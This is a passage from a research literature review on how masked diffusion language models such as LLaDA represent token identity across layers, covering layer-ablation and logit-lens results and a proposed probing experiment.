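Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the closest existing measurement of token identity in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They recorded the hidden states of the instruction-tuned LLaDA while it answered ten GSM8K problems in 64 steps each. The average similarity between adjacent layers was 0.930, and the largest change was between the embeddings and the first layer.

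The lower layers can matter even though the changes are smooth. When Zhong and colleagues removed layers 1 to 4 together, accuracy fell from 70% to zero. They tested only ten problems, so each answer changes the accuracy by 10 points, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Goel and colleagues skipped six layers with little loss, most of them in the lower half of the network, but they avoided removing neighbouring layers.

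Zhong and colleagues also applied LLaDA's output layer to each intermediate layer's states and compared the top prediction with the token in the finished text. They did this separately for positions that were still masked and positions the model had already filled in. A filled-in token normally stays in place, so at these positions the test measures whether the visible token can be recovered with the output layer. Accuracy rises with depth at both kinds of position and is higher at the filled-in ones.

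This result seems to contradict the prediction that LLaDA won't rebuild visible tokens. Rebuilding them may be a side effect of learning to fill in hidden ones. But the measurement can't show whether the visible tokens' identity became less distinct before it was rebuilt, because, like the logit lens, it can miss tokens in lower layers that other methods would recover easily.

Two other studies examine only positions that the model still has to fill in. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains probes on LLaDA's states to predict the lexical class of a hidden token, and finds that this is easier when less of the text is hidden. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the output layer to states from the upper half of LLaDA and Dream to find out when the models' predictions settle. The token at these positions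 isn't in the input, so the results are about how the models predict tokens, not how they retain them.

No published study appears to have trained a probe to identify visible tokens at each layer of a diffusion language model, or to have applied the 2019 clustering estimate to those tokens. A test could run the same ordinary text through LLaDA with, for example, 10%, 50% and 90% of the tokens hidden, and record the states at the visible positions after every layer. A separate probe for each layer, like those of Rizwan and colleagues, would then predict each visible token from its state. Comparing the probes' accuracy with the clustering estimate for the same states would show whether a token had only become less prominent or had also become harder for the probe to read. Results for the last token of words split into several tokens would need to be plotted separately.

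Running the test on Qwen2.5 and Dream would show how conversion affects token identity. Two small models released with *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) would allow a tighter comparison of objectives. Both were trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, and both have 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. The comparison is still imperfect because their attention patterns differ and the diffusion model has 162.7 million parameters, while the left-to-right model has 123.6 million.

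The most informative version of this experiment would train two diffusion models that differ only in whether the loss also includes some visible tokens. If token identity recovered near the output only in the model whose loss includes them, Wettig and colleagues' finding would extend to diffusion training. If it recovered in both, learning to fill in hidden tokens would be enough to make visible ones distinct again.
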